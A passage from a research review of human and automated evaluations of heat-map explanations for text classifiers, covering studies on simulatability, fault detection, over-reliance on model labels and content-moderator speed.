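*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) dealt with the second problem but not the first. Crowdworkers saw film reviews, or newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, with the 10 or 20 highest-scoring words highlighted. They guessed which label a small neural network had given each text. Nguyen included many texts the network had misclassified and warned the workers about them. The table shows the share of correct guesses for film reviews with 10 highlighted words.

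| Source of the highlights | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 57% | 47% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 82% | 75% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 90% | 80% |
| Leaving a word out | 92% | 81% |
| Gradient | 91% | 77% |

The right-hand column is more informative because someone who ignored the highlights and labelled every review correctly would score zero there. People therefore clearly learned something about the network's output from the real highlights. The workers may have relied too much on highlights, though. With random ones, they matched the network on only 57% of the reviews it had classified correctly, although reading those reviews carefully should have been enough to match it.

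Nguyen also checked whether maps that do well in deletion tests help people guess the label. On film reviews the correlations were modest, between 0.15 and 0.37. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts the correlation was slightly negative. One email from the atheism group shows how this can happen. The highlighted words included "thank", "discussions" and "seminary", which are more common in the Christianity posts. The network was confident, but deleting only a few words changed its label, so the map did well in the deletion test. Most workers still guessed the wrong label, because "thank" does not look like evidence of Christianity to anyone who hasn't studied the training data.

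People could see a text's heat map whenever they guessed the classifier's label, so the study shows that highlights convey the label, which moderators normally see anyway. It doesn't show that people learned how the network works. The study also had no group without highlights, so it compared the maps only with random highlights, which may have confused people.

### Guessing without it

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to avoid both problems. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and guessed its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and guessed again for the same new inputs, which never came with explanations. Half of the model's predictions in this test were wrong, so a person who always gave the true label would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original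 input while guessing the output for an edited version.

The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted a BiLSTM's labels for sentences from film reviews, and others predicted whether a different network would say that a person earned more than $50,000, based on a table of facts about that person. LIME was one of five kinds of explanation:

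- Anchor gives a rule, such as "if 'bittersweet' is present, the label is almost always positive".
- Prototype shows the most similar of a set of stored examples, along with word scores.
- Decision boundary shows a series of small edits that flips the label.
- Composite combines all four.

The table gives the change in accuracy after participants saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. It pools the two tests.

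| Explanation | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

LIME produced the only clear improvement, and only on tables. A likely reason is that the table has the same few columns for every person, so what a participant learns about one column also applies to the next person. But most of the words in a film review don't appear in the next one.

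This study's margins of error are too wide to show that heat maps don't help with text, though people often cite it as evidence of that. LIME's true effect on text could be anything from a loss of nearly 9 points to a gain of more than 10. Some participants also said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, which they could not look at while guessing.

A more basic problem is that LIME's scores can lack the information needed to predict the effect of an edit. In one failure, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but the label changed to negative when an edit replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had given each of the three original words a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91. By its formula, removing all three would lower the probability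 by less than 0.12, far too little to change the label, and the formula has no scores for the new words. After seeing explanations, participants guessed right only 7 times out of 13, and no method improved on the guesses made beforehand.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for text, 4.78 out of 7, although it barely changed their accuracy. On the counterfactual test with text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so ratings did not clearly predict accuracy. That is a reason for caution about studies that measure only preferences, such as the one in which online shoppers preferred written reasons to highlights.

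### Editing a text to change its label

Predicting a label may be too hard a test. A person might learn that certain words make a classifier less likely to choose a label, but be unable to weigh everything in a long review. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore also asked people to edit texts so that the classifier became less confident in its label. Anyone who knows even one word that the classifier relies on can lower its confidence somewhat.

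The study used classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are only about 60% accurate at this, while a linear classifier reached 87.8% and BERT 89.8%, so participants had few correct intuitions to rely on. Each participant completed 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed the label, then had three minutes to edit the text while the software updated the classifier's confidence. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change what the review said about the stay.

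Highlights appeared only during practice. To reduce the memory problem, a test review followed every two practice reviews. These are the results for the linear classifier, whose word weights are an exact explanation:

| Group | Labels flipped, practice | Labels flipped, test | Fall in confidence, practice | Fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
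| Word weights highlighted | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |

While the highlights were on screen, participants flipped more than four times as many labels as the group without them. Most of this advantage disappeared once the highlights were gone, although these participants still reduced the classifier's confidence somewhat more. Their guesses about the label were hardly better than chance with or without highlights (54.5% and 53.1%). So people could use the map while it was visible, but they learned little from it that they could apply to a new review. The map may be very useful to an engineer who keeps it open while testing a classifier. There is less reason to expect that a moderator who has seen many maps will learn to recognize when the classifier fails, though 20 practice reviews is not much experience.

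With BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped participants lower the model's confidence in the test phase. Explanations from a linear classifier that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT did help. These explanations highlighted words by their weights in the linear classifier and listed the words with the largest weights. Because the weights are the same for every review, they can't capture how BERT treats a word in a particular sentence, but participants could learn them once and reuse them. Rudin objects that simple imitations of complex models must sometimes be wrong. This one was presumably wrong quite often, but it was still more useful for this task than explanations made for each review.

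### Models in place of people

Human studies are slow and usually small, so some researchers replace the participants with another model. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed training a "student" model to imitate the classifier, which they call the teacher. One student learns from the teacher's labels alone, and another also gets explanations during training. The value of the explanations is

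gain = agreement(student with explanations, teacher) − agreement(student without, teacher)

Neither student sees explanations during testing, so the explanations can't give away the answers. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to limit the student, such as making it smaller than the teacher or giving it less data. Training can then penalise the student when its own explanations differ from the teacher's. The method assumes that a student with good explanations will imitate the teacher better than one with bad explanations or none.

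*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) used stand-ins for human readers to compare highlights of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. The classifiers compared two pieces of text, such as a claim and the evidence for it. In an example from Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints the study, the claim mentions "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence mentions "Los Angeles County". A heat map might highlight "USA" and "California" separately, while a phrase pair shows which part of the claim the classifier connected to which part of the evidence.

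The software finds phrase pairs by scoring every pair of tokens across the two texts, grouping tokens that interact strongly, and averaging the scores in each group. The researchers gave the stand-ins about the same number of highlighted tokens in each format. The table shows how many points the highlights added to the stand-ins' F1 scores for predicting the classifier, averaged over two tasks and three scoring methods. BART is another language model of BERT's generation.

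| Highlights | BERT, marked within the text | BERT, listed after the text | BART, marked within the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Token pairs | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Phrase pairs | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

Phrase pairs did best on average, but their ranking depended on how the researchers displayed the highlights. For BERT, phrase pairs gave the largest gain in five of the six comparisons when the highlights were marked within the text, but in only two when the same highlights were listed after it. Phrase pairs also had lower comprehensiveness than single tokens, because they include words that make the phrase readable but don't affect the prediction.

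Unlike Pruthi's students, these stand-ins also saw highlights for the test texts. Sun and colleagues consider this safe because highlights only repeat words already in the text. However, the choice of words can reveal the classifier's label. Suppose the software highlighted the first word whenever the classifier accepted a claim and the last word whenever it rejected one. A trained stand-in would learn this code and predict the classifier perfectly from highlights that explain nothing. Real scoring methods don't use such a code, but some of the measured gain could come from patterns that no human reader would notice.

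Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a large language model as the guesser instead of training one. The task was question answering, not classification. GPT-5-mini read a Wikipedia passage, a question about it and the answer from one of three smaller language models. It then predicted how that smaller model would answer another question about the passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The table shows the average gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions for each smaller model.

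| Explanation of the original answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence | 13.8 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and token | 8.6 |
| Highest-scoring token | −0.3 |
| Highest-scoring text, put into fluent prose by GPT-4o mini | 2.1 |
| Model's own reason, written after its answer | 3.5 |
| Model's own step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 21.5 |

Single tokens were useless here, and adding them to a sentence made the sentence less useful. Putting the scores into fluent prose also removed most of the benefit. In the earlier study of GPT-3.5's descriptions of heat maps, people strongly preferred fluent text, so the explanations readers like may be quite different from the ones that help them predict the classifier.

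Step-by-step reasoning written by Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which would help in predicting any competent model. For example, one follow-up question was about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which makes it almost obvious that the question can't be answered.

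Hong and Roth also trained student models on the same explanations, following Pruthi's approach. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped them. For explanations based on attribution scores, GPT-5-mini's gains correlated weakly or negatively with the student models' gains, though each correlation rests on few data points. The two kinds of stand-in don't seem to measure the same thing.

Stand-ins are still useful for testing whether highlights contain information that some reader could use. A method that helps no stand-in is a poor candidate for an expensive human study. But a trained stand-in can learn from thousands of examples without fatigue, and the size of a word's coloured box doesn't affect how important it takes the word to be, so a gain for the stand-in doesn't show that a moderator would get the same benefit.

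The evidence that stand-ins match people is also unsettled. Sun and colleagues say that automated simulatability correlates strongly with human studies, citing Pruthi's work. But Arora and colleagues, whose team included Pruthi, wrote in 2021 that they knew of no automatic measure shown to correlate with a human measure of explanation quality. Nguyen had found modest correlations for deletion tests, which they seem to have overlooked. Hong and Roth still treat the match between language models and human readers as an open question.

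### Catching bad models and wrong labels

An analyst may not need to predict every output if she can tell when the classifier is wrong. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested this more directly. They trained convolutional networks on Amazon product reviews and on abstracts of research papers in computer science, mathematics and physics. They gave participants three tasks:

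- **Choosing a model:** participants saw a text with the highlights of a good network and a worse one, which had both given the same label, and chose the more reasonable network.
- **Guessing the label:** they saw only the top three highlighted fragments and guessed the label of the text.
- **Checking uncertain labels:** they saw a label that the network was unsure of, its probabilities, and the fragments for and against it, but not the text. They then chose the label they thought was correct.

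A confident correct answer scored 1, an unconfident one 0.5, and wrong answers scored the same amounts below zero. Half of the texts in each task were ones that the networks had misclassified. These are the average scores for the research abstracts:

| Highlights | Choosing a model | Guessing the label | Uncertain label, correct | Uncertain label, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.32 | −0.30 |
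| LIME | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| LRP, words | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| LRP, short phrases | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.26 |

LIME was very good at showing people which label the network had assigned, even when that label was wrong. This agrees with Nguyen's results. But LIME hardly helped people choose the better network or correct an uncertain label. When the uncertain label was wrong, the average score was negative for every method on both datasets, which suggests that people mostly accepted the network's label. LIME did about as well as random words in these cases.

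Phrases from LRP gave the best overall result for uncertain abstracts, 0.17. In one example, the network had labelled a computer science paper "physics" with a probability of 0.48. The phrases given as evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients". A participant who knew the subject recognised these as computer science and confidently chose the right label, which the network had given a probability of only 0.07. The phrases helped because they told her much more than single words would have, so she could judge the paper for herself.

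The result for choosing a model seems to conflict with the LIME experiments on newsgroup posts, where most people picked the better classifier, but the two tasks differed. The worse newsgroup classifier relied on header terms that were obviously irrelevant to religion, and people saw six posts before deciding. Here, people judged one product review at a time, and no method did significantly better than random highlights. The worse network for these reviews had stopped training too early. It was clearly less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.81 instead of 0.90, but it probably hadn't relied on any one obviously irrelevant feature that a map could reveal.

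Participants also had preferences that had little to do with the quality of the network. When two explanations made about equal sense, they favoured the one with more highlighted fragments. Some rated an explanation lower because a highlight ran awkwardly across the end of a sentence.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) studied errors in a setting closer to moderation, in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. Participants judged whether most people would consider a post toxic, with advice from an unreliable classifier. Highlights had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or on how often they agreed with the classifier, though they did change which kinds of mistakes people made. They also made the task less demanding, which moderators might value even though it does not help them find the classifier's errors.

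### Faults that nobody suspects

In most experiments with planted shortcuts, the researchers know what to look for, but an auditor often doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that relied on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal the signal to someone who did not know what it was. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes seemed to show that a model relied on a signal it did not use.

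The data were images, so the results may not carry over to text. An odd word is easier to notice than a slight blur, and a reader who sees "Posting" highlighted in an argument about God has a good chance of realising that something is wrong. But text classifiers can also use features that don't belong to any one word, such as a message's length or formality. A heat map spreads the effect of such a feature over ordinary words, where an auditor who isn't already thinking about that feature is unlikely to notice it.

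### Comparing many maps

Defenders of heat maps can reply that most of these experiments test an unsystematic way of using them. People look at a handful of maps, try to remember them and form an impression. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) offer a more systematic approach in *Shared Interest*. People first mark the parts of each input that they consider relevant to the correct label. Software then compares these with the parts that the map highlights:

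overlap = parts marked by both / parts marked by either

Suppose a person marks "superb" and "moving" in a film review, and the map highlights "superb" and both words of an actor's name. One of the four distinct words is in both sets, so the overlap is 0.25. Two other measures are the share of the person's words that the map highlights (1/2) and the share of the map's words that the person marked (1/3).

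An auditor can sort thousands of documents by these overlap numbers and by whether the label was right. Correct labels with almost no overlap are a good place to look for shortcuts, because the classifier got the answer from words a person would not have used. When the label is wrong but the overlap is high, the classifier may have combined sensible words badly, as it might with "not good", or the text may be ambiguous. Someone reading maps in random order would take a long time to notice either pattern.

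This fits the human studies reasonably well. Arora's participants learned more about BERT from one set of word weights than from separate maps, and Ribeiro's participants did better when software chose which posts they saw. However, Boggust and colleagues support their method mainly with case studies, which don't show how many faults auditors would find or miss with it.

The method also requires people to mark the relevant words in many documents, which takes a lot of work. Errors in the maps affect its results too, so a low overlap may be due to a bad map instead of a bad classifier. An auditor can often find out which by editing the text, for example by replacing the actor's name with others.

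## Whether heat maps improve decisions

A moderator has to decide correctly whether each post breaks the rules, not predict the classifier or find its faults. To test whether a heat map helps, researchers give some people a text and the classifier's label, give others a heat map as well, and compare how often each group is right. The classifier's own accuracy matters too, because many gains may come from people simply agreeing with a model that is more accurate than they are, as Fok and Weld suspect.

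### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether heat maps help people spot fake reviews of Chicago hotels. Half of the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers who had only imagined a stay wrote the other half. In each version of the experiment, 80 other crowdworkers judged 20 reviews each.

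The classifier was a linear SVM, not a neural network. The heat map coloured the ten words with the largest weights in each review in shades of blue, so it correctly showed which words counted most but not which label each word favoured. Guo and colleagues, who reanalysed the experiment, write in their main text that LIME produced the highlights, but their appendix and the original paper both describe SVM weights. The experiment therefore tested a faithful map of a simple classifier, which is an easier case than most organisations face.

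| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Label and heat map | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the label raised accuracy only slightly above the 51.1% that people managed alone. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small gain came from three practice reviews that participants saw beforehand. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" and "I" in the fake practice review and then looked for the same pattern in later reviews.

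When people could already see the classifier's label, adding the heat map raised their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. But a single sentence about the classifier's accuracy raised it slightly more, and copying every label would have been right 87% of the time.

### Better judgement or more agreement

Participants who saw the label and the heat map agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time. Suppose they had agreed equally often with correct and incorrect labels, without any idea of which were which. They would be right whenever they accepted a correct label or rejected a wrong one, so their accuracy would have been

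0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, only about one point higher. The two figures together imply that the participants accepted about 79% of the correct labels and 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that Lai and Tan report was not statistically significant. The heat map improved decisions mainly by making people follow a classifier that was much better at the task than they were.

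Another group saw the label and the same number of highlighted words, chosen at random. Guo and colleagues estimated how much each addition changed accuracy relative to a group that saw only the review and the label.

| Added to the label | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Two similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random highlights | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

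Random highlights contain no information about the review or the classifier, yet they produced about 70% of the heat map's gain, presumably by making the label look better supported. People agreed with the classifier even more often when they saw the real heat map (78.7%) than when they saw random highlights (73.4%), a difference too large to be chance. Here too, accuracy improved because people agreed more often with a classifier that was usually right.

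The random highlights have a behavioural value of 0.07 under Guo and colleagues' definition, because people who saw them made better decisions. That is fair for this experiment, but it would be a mistake to expect the same benefit elsewhere, because the same increase in agreement with the classifier would have lowered users' accuracy if the classifier had been worse than they were. An organisation testing a heat map should compare it with random highlights as well as with no heat map. Otherwise it can't tell whether its staff are using the information in the map.

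Lai and Tan found a similar effect when they misstated the classifier's accuracy. People who were told it was 50% accurate, no better than chance, still did better than people who were told nothing about its accuracy, apparently because any figure made them trust the classifier more. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times". This wording made the figure easier to understand, and people stopped treating it as a recommendation.

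### Training people beforehand

Readers may get little from highlights because they don't know why a word counts as evidence. In the hotel data, "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review, probably because people who imagine a stay name the city, while real guests mention particular places. Readers can't learn this from seeing "Chicago" highlighted, so Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried teaching people the patterns first, in three experiments with 480 participants each.

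In the first experiment, some participants read rules taken from earlier research, for example that fake reviews say more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Others went through ten example reviews with highlights, and some got both. They then judged new reviews without any help. Accuracy after training was about 60%. Examples that software had chosen to cover the most important words worked no better than random ones, although this method had helped people compare classifiers in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments. People who got both rules and examples were not significantly more accurate than people with no training, but 90% of them called the training helpful.

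In the second experiment, everyone received the rules and examples and then had different kinds of help while judging.

- Highlights in a single colour, like those in the original study, made no significant difference.
- Highlights in green for "genuine" and red for "fake" raised accuracy to about 70%, even when participants didn't see the label.
- Adding the label to the green and red highlights brought no significant further gain.

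Lai and colleagues welcome the second result because people reached this accuracy without being told the classifier's answer and so kept more control over the decision. However, the colours reveal much of that answer. In one fake review they use as an example, seven of the ten highlighted words are red. A participant could follow the majority colour without understanding any of the words, which would also explain why adding the label made so little difference. Only 26 of the 320 people with coloured highlights (8.1%) beat the classifier on the reviews they judged.

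The third experiment compared an SVM with BERT, a neural network. BERT was more accurate (90.9% against 86.3%), but its heat maps were less useful. Without seeing any labels, people did best with highlights from the SVM's weights, next best with LIME scores for BERT, and worst with BERT's attention weights. Training helped with all three. The attention maps were at a disadvantage because attention weights are never negative, so the highlights couldn't be red or green. LIME scores don't have this limitation, so their result suggests that heat maps may become less useful to reviewers when an organisation replaces a simple classifier with a more accurate neural one.

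### When people are as good as the classifier

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that several studies, like the hotel experiment, had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but that in each study the model alone would have done better than the person and the model together. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have removed the person. The researchers therefore designed an experiment in which neither the person nor the model had a large advantage.

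They fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, then picked 50 reviews of each kind so that RoBERTa was right on 84%, about as often as people. Roughly 100 crowdworkers took part in each version. They learned after every review whether they had been right, and earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, which they could not do by copying RoBERTa. The comparison group saw RoBERTa's label and its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to that label. Other groups also saw words highlighted according to their LIME scores. These are the results for beer reviews:

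| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa alone | 0.84 |
| Person with label and confidence | 0.89 |
| Person with label, confidence and highlights | 0.88 |

People with RoBERTa's help did better than RoBERTa alone or people alone, a result Fok and Weld call complementary performance. But they did just as well when RoBERTa's help came without the heat map. The results for book reviews were similar, although RoBERTa's help made less difference there.

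Bansal and colleagues also tried to improve the highlights in several ways. One display highlighted the evidence for both labels in different colours. Another did this only when RoBERTa's confidence was below about 89%, and otherwise highlighted only the evidence for its chosen label. In a third, one of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight, as an upper limit on how good the explanations could be. None of these was significantly better than showing confidence alone. Participants preferred the researcher's highlights, but were no more accurate with them. On beer reviews, 53% found them useful, compared with 38% for the equivalent LIME highlights.

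Confidence scores were hard to improve on because low scores already marked most of RoBERTa's mistakes. RoBERTa misclassified eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those were among the 25 with the lowest confidence, so a participant who accepted the more confident labels and read the other reviews carefully would have checked all but one of the mistakes. But the researchers had first corrected the scores, because RoBERTa's raw probabilities were a poor guide to how often it was right. An organisation would need to do the same before relying on confidence instead of heat maps.

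The highlights may have had a benefit that the experiment didn't measure. Among participants who mentioned using them, 27% of those judging beer reviews and 32% of those judging book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. A moderator with a long queue would value the time saved, unless the highlights made her less accurate.

### Why the two experiments differ

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis confirms that the highlights added little for beer and book reviews. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with people who saw the review, the label and the confidence, with 95% intervals in brackets.

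| Highlights | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| For the predicted label | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| For both labels | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Switching with confidence | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Chosen by a researcher | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

Unlike Hase and Bansal's study, this experiment was large enough to rule out a benefit of more than about two points. The only effect clearly different from zero was a small loss.

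Guo and colleagues attribute the difference from the hotel experiment to how much people already knew. On hotel reviews, people who saw only the text and the label improved on guessing by about a fifth as much as an ideal reader could, so they had a lot of room to improve. On beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's decisions already reflected.

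These estimates are rough. Each review appears only once in the data, so an ideal reader who knew the answer for every text would seem perfect. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar texts and let the ideal reader see only which group each text was in. The participants read the full texts, so the calculated limits don't strictly apply to them.

Another, simpler explanation is how accurate each model was compared with its users. The SVM was 87% accurate on hotel reviews, where people alone were hardly better than chance, so following it more often was bound to help. Following RoBERTa more often would not necessarily help, because it was only about as accurate as its users.

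The comparison groups also differed. In the beer and book experiment, people without highlights still saw RoBERTa's confidence, while the comparison group for hotel reviews had no indication of how reliable the SVM was. People whom Lai and Tan told about the SVM's accuracy reached 74.6% without a heat map, slightly more than the 72.5% of people with one. Much of the heat map's apparent advantage might therefore disappear if the comparison group knew how accurate the classifier was. The original study didn't test this directly, because no group saw both a heat map and the statement of accuracy.

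### When the label is wrong

An average effect near zero can hide two opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for RoBERTa's label made people more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that readers can easily stop at the highlighted words and miss the rest of the text, as with Fok and Weld's film review.

The overall change in accuracy depends on the share p of labels that are right:

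change = p × (gain when the label is right) − (1 − p) × (loss when the label is wrong)

Suppose a heat map raises a moderator's accuracy by 2 points when the label is right and lowers it by 10 points when the label is wrong. If 84% of labels are correct, her overall accuracy rises by only 0.08 points. If half are correct, it falls by 4 points. Users are more likely to appeal when the classifier has made a mistake, so a heat map that seems harmless in the ordinary queue could substantially lower her accuracy on appeals.

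Highlights didn't always make people accept wrong labels. When RoBERTa was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its label were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues think this is because most of RoBERTa's mistakes on books were easy to spot. After seeing a few obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to rely on it less, and 30% said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer reviews. They could learn this quickly because they found out the right answer after every review, whereas a moderator might not find out for weeks, or ever, that a decision was wrong.

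Written explanations can cause the same problem. Bansal and colleagues also gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with a short written argument for the model's answer. These arguments lowered people's accuracy when the answer was wrong. When the model had low confidence, adding an argument for a second answer made people less likely to accept its first choice. But those who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one, and people's accuracy did not significantly improve.

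In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) had 136 people answer questions about short passages with help from a language model. To look more closely at errors, they made half of the model's answers wrong. Depending on their group, participants saw heat maps from integrated gradients or a version of LRP, highlights or written explanations by other people, explanations by ChatGPT, or no explanation. Participants found the highlights made by people more helpful than the heat maps.

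The participants who trusted the model more and were more satisfied with its explanations generally performed worse. Integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest average performance. Two groups without explanations also did better than the groups with LRP maps, human highlights or ChatGPT's explanations, although the differences in performance across all the groups were not statistically significant.

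Pafla and colleagues call this a dilemma, because the better an explanation supports an answer, the more harm it does when the answer is wrong. They suspect that people check whether the highlighted words match their own idea of what is relevant and take a match as confirmation. This fits Rahimi and Jain's finding that people accepted about half of the maps with random highlights. The link between trust and poor performance is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because when a model is wrong half the time, people who trust it more will do worse whether or not they see an explanation. They might have done better than the sceptics with a model that was right 90% of the time.

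### What larger reviews found

The results of individual experiments depend heavily on the task and on how good the model is, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment often supplied several effect sizes because it had several versions or measures. Guo and colleagues cite this review as finding no significant benefit from explanations, but they mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as "370 studies".

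The review expresses each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average performance of people with AI − average performance of the comparison) / standard deviation

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Here g is the difference in standard deviations, so if participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 would mean an improvement of 5 points. Whether the AI gave an explanation or showed its confidence made no significant difference to either result.

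Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people alone were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same procedure for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
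|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at telling when the AI is wrong. If so, knowing the policy may improve a moderator's decisions more than any heat map could.

This review is only indirect evidence about heat maps. It covers explanations of every kind, including those for images and tables, and mostly compares experiments that differ in many other ways, so a real benefit for one kind of explanation on one kind of task could easily go unnoticed. Pafla and colleagues describe an earlier review with stricter requirements, which accepted only nine studies out of hundreds. That review compared AI help with and without explanations, and also found no significant effect on how accurately people classified things.

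A much larger analysis has since produced a result more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed significantly larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

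The new result gives little support to heat maps. The analysis left out simple classifiers, and explanations from generative models are usually written text, so probably few of the explanations were heat maps. Explanations could also produce a larger gain over people alone merely by persuading people to follow a stronger model, as the random highlights did on hotel reviews. The researchers call the comparison exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ from those without them in their tasks or participants.

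In the same analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Nearly all participants in the experiments on hotel, beer and book reviews were crowdworkers, so professionals might benefit more from a heat map than those results suggest.

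## Evidence from moderators, medical coders and lawyers

Heat maps could help professionals more than they help crowdworkers, or less. A moderator who knows the policy well can quickly tell whether a highlighted phrase breaks it, but she might have found the phrase without help. Calabrese and colleagues note that little published research has studied real moderators. Researchers have also studied medical coders and lawyers, but they have rarely measured how much highlights alone help them.

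### Labelled phrases for moderators

Calabrese and colleagues recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, none of them new to the job. Each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three displays:

- the post alone
- the post and the policy rule that it supposedly broke
- the post with coloured phrases, each labelled with its role in the violation

For the post "immigrants are parasites", the third display would mark "immigrants" as both the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The table shows how the two kinds of help changed the moderators' speed.

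| Added to the post | Average change per post | Moderators who got faster | Moderators who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | 20% | 28% |
| Labelled phrases | −1.34 seconds | 36% | 12% |

The labelled phrases saved 7.4% of the moderators' average 18.14 seconds per post, or about half an hour in seven hours of continuous reviewing. Neither display significantly changed their accuracy. Three moderators were slower with the labelled phrases, and all three saw that display first. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from the ones they usually judge, so they probably needed time to adjust. About equal numbers started with each display, so this adjustment should not have distorted the averages much.

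Calabrese and colleagues took the phrases from human annotators because they wanted to know whether good explanations help, and the best available model for producing such explanations had an F1 score of only 53%. They then added errors by hand. One post in ten broke no rule but came with invented evidence of a violation. Another one in ten did break a rule but had the wrong phrases marked. For example, one post called the people of Muslim countries terrorists, but the altered labels gave the writer's trans boyfriend as the target.

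The experiment therefore shows what a good highlight could do for moderators, but it doesn't test a post-hoc heat map, because there was no classifier whose prediction the phrases could explain. The labels also showed moderators what each phrase contributed to the violation, which an attribution score can't do. No group saw the coloured phrases without labels, so the colours alone may have saved less than 1.34 seconds, or nothing.

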